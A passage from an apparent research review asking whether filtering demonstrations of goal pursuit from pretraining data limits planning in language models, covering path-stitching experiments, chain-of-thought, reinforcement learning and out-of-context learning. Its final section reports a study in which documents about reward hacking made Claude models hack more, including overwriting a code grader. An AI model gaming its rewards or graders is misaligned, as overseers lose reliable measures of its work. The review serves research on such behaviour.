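In this format, the voyages give two training steps with destination E. At C the next port is D, and at D the next port is E. Only D and E therefore count as observed to reach E. C is excluded because it was the source of that voyage.

Suppose that all scores start at zero, so that the model gives each of the six ports a probability of 1/6. For the two steps towards E, the formula gives

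∂L/∂V(E,D) = 2/6 − 1 = −2/3

∂L/∂V(E,B) = 2/6 − 0 = 1/3

∂L/∂V(E,F) = 2/6 − 0 = 1/3

Training moves each score in the opposite direction to its derivative, so D's score rises while the scores of B and F fall by the same amount. B's and F's scores remain equal throughout training because the steps from C and D don't distinguish B from F.

Suppose a ship is at A and has to reach E. The table M contains legs from A to B and from A to F, which is a dead end. B and F have the same score in V, so any preference the model shows between them comes from M, which does not depend on the destination. The model may also output D, which has a high score as a step towards E but no direct link from A.

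This changes if we add a log of a ship that sailed from another port, G, through B, C and D to E. B now appears as a step towards E, so its score rises above F's. The model at A will choose B even though no log contains both A and E, and it can find the rest of the route in the same way. This is stitching by Ghugare and colleagues' definition. The model does this by adding a score from one log to a score from another, without working through the route in between.

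A model trained to predict the next word can therefore join fragments when one of the ports next to the ship has already appeared on a voyage to the destination, but not when it would have to infer that B leads to E from the facts that B leads to C and C leads to E.

Wang, Shen and colleagues argue that learning an unobserved link would raise the training loss. This is true in their simplified model because V(E,B) affects the predictions at every port. Raising it would improve predictions for a ship at A bound for E, but no training sequence contains such a ship, so the only effect on the loss would come from slightly worse predictions at C and D. A larger network might avoid this increase in loss by treating A and E as a special combination. Training still wouldn't push it toward the right answer, because the training loss doesn't cover that combination.

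### Accuracy by the number of joins

The researchers sorted test pairs by how far they were from anything in the training sequences. A pair has degree 0 if the source has appeared in training as a step towards the target. It has degree 1 if the source has not, but at least one of its neighbours has. It has degree 2 if the lowest degree from any neighbour to the target is 1, and all remaining pairs have degree 3. With the three original voyages, C to E has degree 1, B to E has degree 2 and A to E has degree 3. Adding the voyage from G lowers the degree of A to E to 1.

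The full transformers in *ALPINE*, which had up to six layers and six attention heads, behaved much as the simplified analysis predicts. Accuracy was usually much lower at degree 2 and above. In the single-layer models whose internals the researchers examined, true but unobserved links scored almost the same as nodes that couldn't reach the target. The models also did very well on Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle about stacking blocks, but that puzzle had no pairs of degree 2 or more, so it didn't test longer joins.

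In *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on many random networks of 100 nodes. They trained the models on all the direct links plus 10% of the connected pairs, and tested them on the remaining pairs. They also trained models to predict several words ahead. The figures are the percentage of test prompts for which the model wrote a valid path.

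| Training in the experiments of Zhong and colleagues | Degree 0 | Degree 1 | Degree 2 | Degree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next word only | 92.6 | 86.6 | 63.8 | 30.8 |
| Two words ahead, Meta's design | 92.0 | 85.5 | 66.4 | 36.1 |
| Two words ahead, DeepSeek's design | 93.7 | 88.8 | 67.8 | 31.9 |
| Two words ahead, with both additions | 94.6 | 90.1 | 72.6 | 43.8 |
| Three words ahead, with both additions | 93.6 | 89.7 | 72.8 | 45.2 |

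With ordinary next-word training, accuracy fell by about two thirds between degree 0 and degree 3. Overall accuracy was still 89% because most test pairs had degree 0 or 1, so the average alone would have hidden the drop almost completely.

The 63.8% at degree 2 probably overstates how often the models joined fragments. In a network with many routes, a model that simply picks an adjacent node will sometimes reach the target by luck.

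### Training that looks further ahead

Training a model to predict two words ahead can teach it some of the missing links. Suppose that a ship bound for E sails from P to C to D to E, while a separate log contains a leg from Q to D. At P, the model has to predict that D comes two steps later. It can do this by raising the scores of all ports that lead to D, including Q. It then learns that Q is a useful step towards E, although no ship that called at Q was bound for E. As a side effect, it also becomes slightly more likely to predict a direct leg from P to Q, which may not exist.

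The gains in the table are modest without the two additions in the last rows. DeepSeek's design alone improves degree-3 results by about one percentage point, which is within the margin of error. For the additions, the researchers showed the true next node during training to the part of the model that predicts further ahead, and they made that part a small transformer instead of a single matrix. These changes produced larger gains, but the best models still failed on more than half of the degree-3 pairs.

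The benefit also depends on the network having large enough vectors. With 300 nodes and the original vector size, plain two-word prediction scored 50.1% at degree 2, compared with 56.2% for next-word prediction. With larger vectors, two-word prediction was again slightly better, at 57.5% compared with 55.9%. Meta and DeepSeek have both used this kind of training in language models, so the result is relevant to real systems, but it doesn't suggest that predicting a few words ahead removes the difficulty.

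Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning*, trained an imitation network both to copy actions and to predict its own internal representation of a later state in the same trajectory, at a randomly chosen distance. This encourages the network to represent a state and its likely futures in similar ways. In the voyage example, it would represent E and C similarly, because E follows C in the second log. A model at A that has to reach E would then act as if its goal were C, and would choose B.

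The extra training used each trajectory separately, without dynamic programming. Over eight benchmark datasets, mostly mazes, it raised the average success rate from 26% to 35%. In one large maze, the rate rose from 3% with plain imitation to 19%. Predicting only the next state gave no improvement on average, so predicting further ahead seems to matter. No method reached the most distant goals in the largest maze, which would have required joining about eight trajectories. The researchers also chose the weight of the extra training separately for each dataset, which may make the gains look somewhat more reliable than they are.

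*Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct challenge to the idea that stitching needs dynamic programming. Temporal-difference learning is the usual way to do dynamic programming with a neural network. The alternative, Monte Carlo learning, evaluates each action by what eventually followed in the same trajectory. In both cases the network acts as a critic, scoring the available actions instead of copying recorded ones.

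The agents had to carry boxes to marked places on a grid. In one experiment, some boxes were already in place during training but none were at test time, so an agent that had only needed to move two boxes now had to move three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods handled this nearly as well as the task they had trained on, and larger critics narrowed the gap. The researchers conclude that network size matters more for stitching than the choice between the two kinds of learning.

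Their other experiment is closer to the voyages, and its results are less encouraging. In training, the agents moved boxes between adjacent quarters of the grid. The test required a diagonal move, which an agent could make by joining two familiar moves at a shared quarter. Monte Carlo methods did much worse on the diagonal move even with one box. A temporal-difference method did almost perfectly with one box but failed completely with four. It often failed because the agent set down a box in the final quarter too early, creating an arrangement it had never seen in training.

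The agents succeeded without dynamic programming mainly on a task where the new problem was a larger version of familiar ones. Joining two sequences at a shared point, which the voyages require, remained hard. The agents also collected 500 million steps of their own experience and could try actions to see what happened, neither of which a model reading a fixed corpus can do during pretraining.

The finding about size also seems to conflict with Ghugare and colleagues, who saw no benefit from extra layers, but the experiments differ in too many ways to settle this. The box experiments used critics with new experience, while Ghugare and colleagues used imitation of fixed data. The larger critics in the box experiments were also much wider, not just deeper.

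### From artificial networks to web text

Every training sequence in *ALPINE* gives a target and then lists the steps that lead to it, so each one is a short demonstration. A strict filter like the one described in section 1 would remove them all. These experiments therefore can't test the strong claim that a model becomes goal-directed without any demonstrations. They are more informative about the weak claim, because they show how demonstrations of some paths help a model with others.

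On that evidence, the harm from removing a document depends on what remains. If a filter deletes the voyage from G, the journey from A to E returns from degree 1 to degree 3, and the training data no longer favors choosing B. If dozens of other ships called at B on their way to E, deleting one log changes almost nothing. Filtering should therefore hurt most for goals that few documents support, and hardly at all for goals that many documents support in different ways. This extrapolates from small networks, and nobody is known to have tested it by filtering a real corpus.

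Web text also contains many statements that connect distant points in a plan without describing the steps between them. "Most surgeons first take a degree in medicine" links an early step to a much later outcome. Biographies do the same when they mention a person's schooling and later career together. In the toy model, sentences like these would fill in some of the reachability that the individual steps leave out. The limitation would matter more for plans that nobody has described, even in outline.

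Another difference is that each toy model memorised a single network of nodes with meaningless names. It had no other networks from which to learn the general rule that if B leads to C and C leads to E, then B leads to E. A language model is trained on text about many journeys, careers and chemical reactions, and it might learn the rule from cases where all three facts appear. These experiments don't show that it does, or that it can apply such a rule in a single step.

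Meaningful names could help in a simpler way, through internal maps like those in section 2. If C, D and E are close together on the map and B is close to C, a model might choose B because it lies in the right direction. This would resemble the effect of the extra training in Lawson and colleagues' experiments. It would also sometimes mislead the model, since F could be close to E on the map but have no onward ship.

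The effect of model size is harder to judge. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, deeper models with more attention heads were only slightly better at degree 2, but even the largest was very small. The problem in the voyages comes from what the training loss rewards, and a larger model is trained on the same loss. But a larger model has more ways to fit the same data, and some may generalise better, as the box experiments suggest. It seems reasonable to expect large language models to join some fragments in their weights and to become less reliable as the number of joins grows.

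Checking this on a real model would be difficult. The designers of the standard mazes thought their test required stitching, and they had complete control over a small dataset. For a model trained on trillions of words, a researcher would have to show that no document connects the start of a task to its goal, even indirectly.

### Starting again after a mistake

A model that can't tell B from F may still reach E if it gets several attempts. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same kind of paths, plus sequences with one impossible step followed by a special stop signal. The models learned to produce the signal after taking a step that didn't exist in the network. A simple program outside the model then discarded the attempt and restarted from the original prompt.

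Noticing an impossible step requires only adjacency, since the model has to know whether two nodes are directly linked. It doesn't need to know which nodes lead to the target. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability π, and the model checks every step correctly, the chance of success within K attempts is

1 − (1 − π)^K

In the voyages, a model that picks B half the time and makes no mistakes after that has π = 1/2. If it goes to F instead, it can't go any further, so it stops and the program starts again. Three attempts would give it a 7/8 chance of reaching E. The researchers point out that retrying can therefore make up for reachability that the model never observed. They report that retrying made planning more reliable on random networks, in mazes and in Countdown, a number puzzle.

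In this case the joining no longer happens in the weights alone, because the outside program turns the model's guesses into a search. But the program contains no information about ports or routes. The model needs only to know the individual legs and recognise a step that isn't among them. It can learn the legs from ordinary logs, even when nobody in them is trying to reach E.

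## Joining fragments through written reasoning and later training

A language model can also join fragments by writing out its reasoning, without an outside program to restart it. When a user asks how to get a ship from A to E, the model can write the route port by port before it answers, using each port it writes to predict the next. Voyage logs cover each of these predictions, with one showing a ship going from B to C and another from C to D, so only the direct question about A and E is new.

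Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, argue that it helps because documents are local, meaning that each one covers a few closely connected things. Their example is a question about the climate of France's capital. An encyclopedia's page on France names the capital and its page on Paris describes the climate, but few pages do both. A model that first writes "the capital of France is Paris" has replaced one unfamiliar question with two familiar ones. In terms of probabilities,

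P(climate | country) = Σ P(climate | city) · P(capital is that city | country)

where the sum runs over cities. This holds if the country tells us nothing more about the climate once we know the city.

Prystawski and colleagues prove a version of the argument for a chain of variables in which each depends only on the one before. The model sees only neighbouring pairs in training, and a term in the training objective pulls all its estimates slightly towards uniform guessing. For neighbours, it learns a mixture that gives weight w to the true probability and 1 − w to the uniform guess 1/m, where m is the number of possible values. For two variables that never appear together, only the pull is left, so a direct estimate is just 1/m. If w is the same at every step, and the true probabilities meet a symmetry condition, then chaining n steps gives

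wⁿ · p + (1 − wⁿ)/m

where p is the true probability. The squared bias is (1 − wⁿ)² times that of the direct estimate. With w = 0.9 and four steps, as from A to E, that is about 12%. With twenty steps it is about 77%. So writing the steps always helps in this setting, but the errors in the individual steps accumulate and the advantage shrinks as the chain gets longer.

### A network of a hundred variables

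The experiments used less tidy networks, each with 100 binary variables and 100 random links between them. Each variable's value depended on the variables that linked to it. The researchers generated 100 networks and kept the ten in which the two variables in each pair they planned to withhold were most informative about each other. For each of these ten, they trained a small transformer of about 33 million parameters from scratch on a million samples.

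Each sample works like a short document, listing the values of a randomly chosen variable and others within a few links of it in lines such as "X42=1". Each variable has a 20% chance of being left out. In each network, the researchers withheld 25 pairs of variables that were strongly related despite having no direct link, so the two variables in a pair never appeared in the same sample.

The researchers used two comparison conditions. In one, each sample included almost every variable, though still never both members of a withheld pair. In the other, they took the neighbourhoods from a different network, so variables that appeared together usually had little influence on each other.

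After about 920 million tokens of training, the researchers gave each model the value of one variable in a withheld pair and asked for the probability of the other. The model either answered directly or wrote the values of some other variables first. Either the researchers chose intermediate variables that connected the pair, or the model chose its own and kept writing until it reached the variable in question. For both methods that involved writing other values first, the researchers averaged ten attempts.

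With local samples, both written methods were clearly more accurate than direct answers, and the models did about as well when they chose the variables themselves as when the researchers chose them. Writing about irrelevant variables didn't help. Writing helped little or not at all when the samples contained nearly all the variables, and it failed with the wrong neighbourhoods because the models had no reliable local steps to chain. Pairs of variables that had appeared together in local samples didn't need intermediate steps, since direct estimates for them were almost perfect (mean squared error of 0.003 to 0.004).

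Training on local samples also took less data. A model trained on nearly complete samples, with no pairs withheld, needed about 650 million tokens before its direct answers were as good as those a model trained on local samples reached with written steps after about 200 million. This suggests that filtering a corpus so that it never shows all the relevant information together does not necessarily make a model learn less from it.

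The samples contained no reasoning and listed variables in random order, but the models still wrote useful intermediate steps. After local training, the variables they wrote blocked every path of influence between the known variable and the target in 70% of attempts, compared with 34% after training on the wrong neighbourhoods. This is the best evidence in this area that useful written steps can arise without demonstrations.

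It falls well short of planning, though. The models had learned which variables tend to appear together, and they kept listing them until they reached the target. The first line of every sample also named the sample's last variable as the target, which probably helped steer the list. The researchers did the averaging, and with only one or two attempts, the written methods were less accurate than direct answers.

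### Two facts from separate documents

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested ordinary language models on invented facts. For example, Russ is married to Hay in one training document, Hay was born in a city called Showing in another, and the test question is where Russ's spouse was born. The researchers created 693 such pairs of facts and phrased each question about them in 30 ways. For 450 of the pairs, the finetuning data also included the combined question, answered both directly and with the steps written out. They tested the models on the remaining 243 pairs, which appeared only as separate facts.

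The researchers finetuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All four models learned the separate facts and did well on the combined questions when they could write the spouse's name first. When the models had to name the city immediately, they did no better than chance. For Llama and Qwen, the researchers could also check the probabilities, and they found that the models gave the right city about the same probability as an answer taken from another question.

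Two attempts to repair this failed. A transformer processes text through a series of layers, so it has to find the spouse in an earlier layer than the birthplace. The researchers trained the marriages into the first layers and the birthplaces into later ones, but this didn't help. If layer order were the only problem, the model should have answered about half of the questions correctly from the start. They also trained a middle layer to represent the spouse whenever a question required it, but this did not carry over to the test questions. They suspect that the model's internal representation of "Hay" as the answer to one question doesn't match its representation of "Hay" as the start of another. When the model writes the name out, it can read the answer back as input for the next step.

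However, Llama scored above chance when both facts had been in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. It could also combine an invented fact with one it had learned in pretraining. For example, after learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language is Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of that person's favourite language without writing "Scala". Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly. It recalled the real-world fact about 65% of the time, so it combined the two facts in at best around a third of the cases where it could have.

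A pretraining filter leaves fragments in the data, and the model learns them in pretraining, so the result with one real-world fact may be more relevant. Balesni and colleagues also cite a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals that found genuine two-step lookups alongside shortcuts. But they warn that success on real facts is hard to interpret, because the two facts may have appeared together in the corpus.

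The models that did well with written steps had already been trained as chat assistants, and their finetuning data contained hundreds of combined questions with the steps written out. The experiment shows that a model can combine facts from separate documents by writing out the steps, but not that it would start writing the intermediate fact without training on such examples.

For the voyages, the model also has to write the right steps. If it writes the route forwards from A, it has to choose between B and F, and nothing in the logs favours B. If it works backwards from E, each port has only one recorded predecessor: D, then C, then B, then A. But language models often learn a relation in one direction only. A model may learn that X is Y and fail to answer that Y is X, which researchers call the reversal curse. Balesni and colleagues arranged the facts in their shared documents to avoid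 this problem, but logs that list ports in sailing order might teach a model what follows C and not what precedes it. The model would also need to learn that working backwards is worth trying.

### Whether reinforcement learning joins skills

Reinforcement learning is one way for a model to learn this. After pretraining, developers have the model attempt many problems, usually writing its reasoning as it goes, and training makes rewarded attempts more likely. The reward indicates which written steps led to the goal, even if no training document showed this. Researchers dispute whether this training can create a new ability or only amplifies one the model already had.

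The case for amplification rests partly on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Reinforcement learning raises pass@k for a single attempt, but the original model catches up as k grows. This suggests that the original model could already produce the right answers, but did so less often.

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has, using invented functions that transform strings of text. The model first learned each function separately, by next-token prediction. Reinforcement learning then taught it to apply one function to the output of another, including for combinations it had not practised. It could also handle chains of more than two functions, which the reinforcement learning had not included. The skill transferred to a different task, where the model knew the separate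 operations but had never practised combining them. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results.

That contrast matters here because pretraining is next-token training. On this evidence, a model might finish pretraining with the pieces of an ability but no sign that it can combine them, and then learn to combine them from rewards. Yuan and colleagues argue that the original model catches up in pass@k only on tasks where it was already fairly good.

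The model learned to combine functions only when the reinforcement learning included problems that required it. When the researchers rewarded the model only for using single functions, it improved at those but still failed to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar result for operations on arrays and other structures. Training on single operations did not reliably improve performance on sequences of them, but training on sequences did, and it mostly preserved or improved performance on the single operations. In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) finds that models trained on two skills separately, often to above 69% accuracy on each, almost always failed on problems that needed both.

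These negative results are less reassuring for filtering than they look, because developers who want a capable agent will train it on whole tasks.

*Select and Improve* (2026) poses a more serious challenge to Yuan and colleagues, since its reinforcement learning did use combined problems. Each problem chained three to five small calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reinforcement learning extended the skill to these longer chains when the earlier finetuning had included some two-part examples, but without them the model did not improve, even though it could do every part separately. The paper acknowledges that this result is in tension with the string experiments.

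The results may differ because of how often the models succeeded by chance at the start. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur. Suppose training samples eight independent attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1/20, the chance of at least one success is about 34%. If the probability is 1/1000, the chance is about 0.8%, so the model would learn nothing from more than 99% of the problems. A few examples with two parts might be enough to raise a model's success rate from the lower level to the higher one. The string experiments could start with chains of two functions, whereas the calculations had at least three parts. This is a guess, but it would explain how both results could be right.

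### What has to be there beforehand

If that explanation is right, the effect of filtering a corpus depends on whether what remains is enough for reinforcement learning to get started. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, studied this with synthetic biographies. Their models had to combine facts stored in the weights with new facts given in the prompt. Reinforcement learning produced this combined skill only if the model had first mastered recalling stored facts and using new ones as separate skills. The biographies only supplied facts to look up, so the result is evidence about joining knowledge rather than pursuing goals.

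*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that controlled every stage of training. Models applied their reasoning in rare kinds of context only if pretraining had included some exposure to those contexts, though a minimal amount was enough. With the same total computation, adding mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, improved results by 10.8% over reinforcement learning alone on the hardest problems that differed from the training ones. If goal pursuit behaves in the same way, a filter that removes most demonstrations of it but misses a few may still leave enough for later training to build on.

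*Primitives and Paths* (2026) concludes from Yuan and colleagues' work that later training can teach a model a task even when the data contain no complete successful attempt at it, because the ingredients may exist separately. It also describes research on mathematics in which reinforcement learning mainly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they already knew, while weak planning limited them on unfamiliar problems. That limit is encouraging for a filter aimed at goal-directedness, since the filter is supposed to weaken planning.

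A study of web search comes closer to goal-directedness than the work above. Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-Training to Obtain Them*, compared successful and failed searches by AI agents and identified four useful habits: checking information against several sources, weighing the authority of sources, changing the search strategy based on results, and recovering from mistakes. The last two are forms of replanning.

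Reinforcement learning alone did not teach these habits to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and most of them became rarer. The share of searches in which the model recovered from a mistake fell from 39.7% to 11.2%, though its average score over three benchmarks rose from 7.7 to 13.9. When the researchers first finetuned it on a stronger model's demonstrations of all four habits, the score after reinforcement learning was 22.3. Rewarding the habits directly made them more frequent but gave worse results than ordinary reinforcement learning, apparently because the model imitated their surface features.

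The demonstrations worked about as well when their searches ended in a wrong answer. After reinforcement learning, models that started from failed searches scored 23.5, and those that started from successful ones scored 23.6. A filter for successful goal pursuit would therefore miss much of the relevant text, because an account of a sensible search that found nothing could be as useful as one of a search that succeeded.

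This favours the view that demonstrations supply something reinforcement learning can't easily produce alone. But the study covers only one kind of task and models with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters. The models had also presumably seen many demonstrations in pretraining, so it measures the value of adding more, well-chosen ones.

### Small agents trained on demonstrations

The opposite extreme is a model that learns from demonstrations and almost nothing else. In *ZeroHero*, Sorokin, Volovikova and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 5 to 50 million parameters from random weights, without any general text. A larger language model acted as the expert in each environment. The agents first learned to reproduce its responses from successful episodes, then trained with reinforcement learning in the same environment.

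The agents learned Crafter, a survival game with 22 achievements; WebShop, a simulated store where the agent must find and buy a requested product; and a set of household tasks with incomplete instructions, where the agent must ask for the missing information. Each decision in a demonstration counts as one training example. With the smallest sets of demonstrations, success was rare outside Crafter, at most 3.4% in the store and 9.7% on household tasks. A larger agent was not always better. With the largest set for the household tasks, about 63,000 decisions, the 10-million-parameter agent succeeded 67.2% of the time and the 50-million-parameter agent only 41.0%.

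After reinforcement learning, some agents outperformed the experts they had learned from. On household tasks they had not trained on, the agents averaged a 74.4% success rate, compared with 67.9% for the expert. In the store, the best agent scored slightly below its expert, 67.2% to 70%. A version of the Crafter agent that saw the screen instead of a text description averaged 8.96 achievements after demonstrations alone and 18.48 after 50 million decisions of further training. Published scores for much larger general models are lower (16.90 for GPT-6 Astra), but those models read text and the evaluations differed, so the scores are weak evidence of which agent is better.

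These results show that a narrow form of goal-directedness may need only a few demonstrations. They don't show that demonstrations are necessary, since every agent started from them. They also don't show much generality, because each agent learned a single environment. A model pretrained on a filtered corpus would differ greatly from these agents, because it would have learned a lot about shops, households and tools from text with little or no goal pursuit. It might need even fewer demonstrations to use that knowledge.

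### Judging a filter by what comes after

Testing only the pretrained model can therefore overstate or understate a filter's effect. Suppose a filter lowers a model's score on planning tasks from 40 to 10, and the unfiltered and filtered models then go through the same reinforcement learning. If they reach 65 and 60, the filter has achieved little, because the filtered model still had the components of planning and reinforcement learning combined them. If they reach 65 and 12, the filter has achieved more than the first test suggested, because the filtered model succeeded too rarely to learn.

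The search experiments contain a small real example. After finetuning but before reinforcement learning, the models that Jin and colleagues trained on demonstrations of the four habits scored 11.8, slightly below the 12.6 of models trained on demonstrations chosen only for their correct answers. After reinforcement learning, the models trained on the four habits scored higher, at 22.3 compared with 20.0.

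A fair test would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same later training and measure how much the filtered model needs to catch up. Some runs should use rewards alone, and others should add a small set of demonstrations, because developers commonly add them when turning a language model into an agent. Anyone who downloads the weights of an open model can add them too. If a few tens of thousands of recorded decisions are enough for the filtered model to catch up, as the results of Sorokin and colleagues make plausible for narrow tasks, the filter would only delay a determined developer. No known experiment has made this comparison with a language model whose pretraining corpus lacked demonstrations.

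## From descriptions of behaviour to behaviour and goals

A model could know how captains choose routes and still choose badly when a user asks it for the next port. Similarly, *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang et al., 2022) found that language models could break a task into steps without further training, but the steps often didn't match any action available in the simulated home where the plan had to run. The plans became more workable when the researchers conditioned the model on existing demonstrations and translated its steps into permitted actions.

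Those models had presumably read many demonstrations in pretraining too. To judge what a filter would change, it helps to look separately at learners that only watch others act, those that only read descriptions of behaviour, and those that must infer what sort of character produced a text.

### Learning to experiment by watching

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether someone could learn to be a scientist just by reading about other people's experiments. They trained agents only to predict an expert's next action in recorded episodes, then let the agents act for themselves.

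Each episode had a new system of five variables, A to E, some of which influenced others. The strengths of these influences changed between episodes, and the system added random noise. For the first five steps, the expert experimented by setting each variable in turn to 4 or −4 and observing the others. The environment then specified one variable, and the expert took the action that would make it as high as possible.

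In the training episodes, D never influenced E, even indirectly, though the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test episodes, D did influence E, either as the best variable to set or as a link on the path from the best one. The agents couldn't treat the variables as interchangeable, because their networks had separate inputs and actions for each.

The agents still earned close to the best possible reward. Since cruder strategies also earn some reward, the researchers compared the agents' choices with four of them. One repeats the action that gave the target its highest value during the experiments. Another picks the action that changed the target most, and reverses it if the change was downwards. The other two use only correlations, and one of them controls for the other variables.

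An example shows how the first two can fail. Suppose E depends on C with strength 2 and on B with strength 0.8, and ignore the noise. In these systems, a negative result shrinks to a fifth of its size. If the expert happened to test C at −4 and B at 4, the results would be

E = 2 × (−4) × 0.2 = −1.6 after setting C

E = 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 after setting B

B produced both the highest value and the largest change, so both strategies would set B to 4 again. But setting C to 4 would raise E to 8. The agents matched the expert's choices significantly more often than they matched any of the four cruder strategies, including in the test episodes.

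The agents also needed to run their own experiments. Those that could only observe the variables, or that skipped the first phase, did much worse. So the agents had learned how to find out what influences what, and could apply this to a link the expert had never used.

How well the agents generalised depended heavily on the variety of the demonstrations. The original training data covered 1,277 patterns of influence. Agents trained on 428 patterns generalised less well, and those trained on 195 did poorly. Episodes were effectively unlimited in every case, so more demonstrations of the same few patterns would not have helped. If language models are similar, filtering out most demonstrations may have little effect when the rest still cover many kinds of task, but could have a larger effect when they cover only a few. No known study has tested this on text.

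All the training data in this study were expert demonstrations, so, like the path experiments in section 3, the study can't test the strong claim. Lampinen and colleagues limit their conclusion to data that include an expert intervening, perhaps with explanations. Their agents still exploited a causal link when every demonstration of it was withheld from training, which is consistent with the weak claim.

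### What explanations add

In a second environment, objects differed in colour, shape and texture. A hidden rule determined which of these features mattered, and the agent earned a reward for choosing the object that was unique in that feature. The agent could first experiment by changing a feature of an object and seeing whether the resulting odd one out earned a reward.

The researchers also trained the agents to predict short explanations, such as a statement that the rule concerned shape, and this made them learn and generalise better. In a related experiment, the rewarded object was unique in all three features during training, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that had predicted explanations about shape later chose by shape, and those that had predicted explanations about texture chose by texture. The explanations showed no actions, but they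 determined how the agents generalised from the same ambiguous rewards. Textbooks contain a lot of such text, and a filter that removes demonstrations would leave most of it in.

Lampinen and colleagues then gave a text version of the task to Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next token. The prompt contained four worked examples whose rules involved only two of the features, such as colour and shape. The model then had to experiment and choose in a game whose rule involved the third. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations and written reasoning and the model could write its own. Without them, it succeeded at some new games about the two features in the examples but did not generalise to the third.

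The researchers chose each prompt from ten candidates, using test games that involved only the two features already shown, so the choice gave the model no advantage on the third. They also found that the examples had to test the features in a fixed order. The model therefore needed fairly careful demonstrations in its prompt, in addition to its pretraining.

Lampinen and colleagues use these results to answer the argument that a model trained on passive text can learn only correlations. They point out that a scientific article describes what happened when someone intervened, even if the model only reads about it. Reports of experiments partly solve the problem, raised in Section 1, that event reports may not tell a model what would follow if someone chose to act. "We raised the temperature and the yield fell" records an action and its effect, although a strict enough filter might classify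 it as a demonstration.

### Chatbots that nobody demonstrated

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) finetuned language models on documents that described the tasks of seven invented chatbots but never showed the chatbots performing them. Pangolin, for example, answers in German, and Aardvark responds to a country's name with its international calling code. At test time, the researchers gave the model a question in English and asked for Pangolin's answer, leaving no room for written reasoning. The model had to recall the description and then follow it.

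After finetuning on 300 copies of each description, GPT-3 scored at most 6%, compared with 2% before, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in the scoring. When they replaced the copies with 300 rephrasings, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", the score rose to 17%. Adding demonstrations of three other chatbots' tasks raised it further, but the demonstrations did not help without the rephrasings.

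Larger models did better. Much of the difference was in how well the models acted on the descriptions, since even the smallest could learn to recall them. A model can therefore recall how an agent behaves without being able to behave that way.

A harder version split the information between documents. One document said that Latent AI makes Pangolin, another said that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model averaged 9% over all the tasks. However, with one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered in German most of the time, which is hard to explain unless they had combined the two facts. The low average is consistent with later work by Balesni and colleagues, in which models struggled to combine separately learned facts without writing out the steps.

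The tasks were also familiar. GPT-3 could already answer questions in German, so it only had to learn from the description when to do so. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that a novel task would be a tougher test. A sentence such as "good navigators work back from the destination" might help a model that can already work backwards, but there's no evidence here that it would teach a model how to.

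### When a description makes a reward easier to find

A description can also matter by changing what reinforcement learning discovers. In a further experiment, Berglund and colleagues asked LLaMA-7B to write a film review as Pangolin, and rewarded it according to

R = sentiment + 10 × G

where sentiment is a score from 0 to 1 for how positive the review is, and G is 1 if the review is in German and 0 otherwise. The prompt was in English and didn't mention German. Before this stage, one group of models had read the descriptions of all the chatbots, while a control group had read the same material without the descriptions of Pangolin.

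The control models learned to write more positive reviews, and their reward levelled off at 0.94. They never learned to write in German, which was also rewarded. Among the models that had read about Pangolin, 88% of reviews were in German after 500 training updates, and the average reward was 9.16. These figures are averages over 50 runs.

A few demonstrations may produce the first successes that reinforcement learning needs (Section 4). In this experiment, descriptions produced them instead. The finetuning data included demonstrations of other chatbots' tasks, but none of a chatbot answering in German. If planning works in the same way, a filtered corpus that still describes how people plan could help a model produce its first successful plans, which the rewards would then reinforce. But planning is much harder to discover by chance than a change of language.

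### Documents about cheating on rewards

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested descriptions of a more general tendency, reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that violates the intent of the request. The researchers, mostly at Anthropic, generated two sets of documents. In one, Claude cares about maximising its reward above all else and always reward hacks when it can. In the other, it follows the user's intent and never reward hacks. Both sets discuss reward hacking without showing an instance of it.

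These documents stated both the goal and the tendency outright. The model had to recognise an opportunity in a new task and work out how to cheat. In one task, cheating meant writing an exaggerated product review, and in another it meant agreeing with the user's politics. In a third, the model could overwrite the function that graded its code.

In the largest model, training on documents that described reward hacking raised the rate of hacking from 4.7% to 9.1% of responses, and training on documents that described the opposite behaviour lowered it to 3.5%. In Haiku, a separate model, the first set raised the rate from 4.1% to 7.2% and the second lowered it to 2.9%. One of the other models did not hack more after training on documents about hacking, and the researchers don't know why.

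The share of the largest model's private notes that included reasoning about how to get a high reward also rose, from 0.5% to 7.3%, and the increase was bigger in larger models. This reasoning is closer to goal-directedness than the hacking itself, because the model was considering how actions would affect its reward, a goal attributed to it in documents it had read. Blatant cheating remained very rare. After light further training, the model that had read about reward hacking tried to overwrite the grading function in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for a model that had read neither set of documents.

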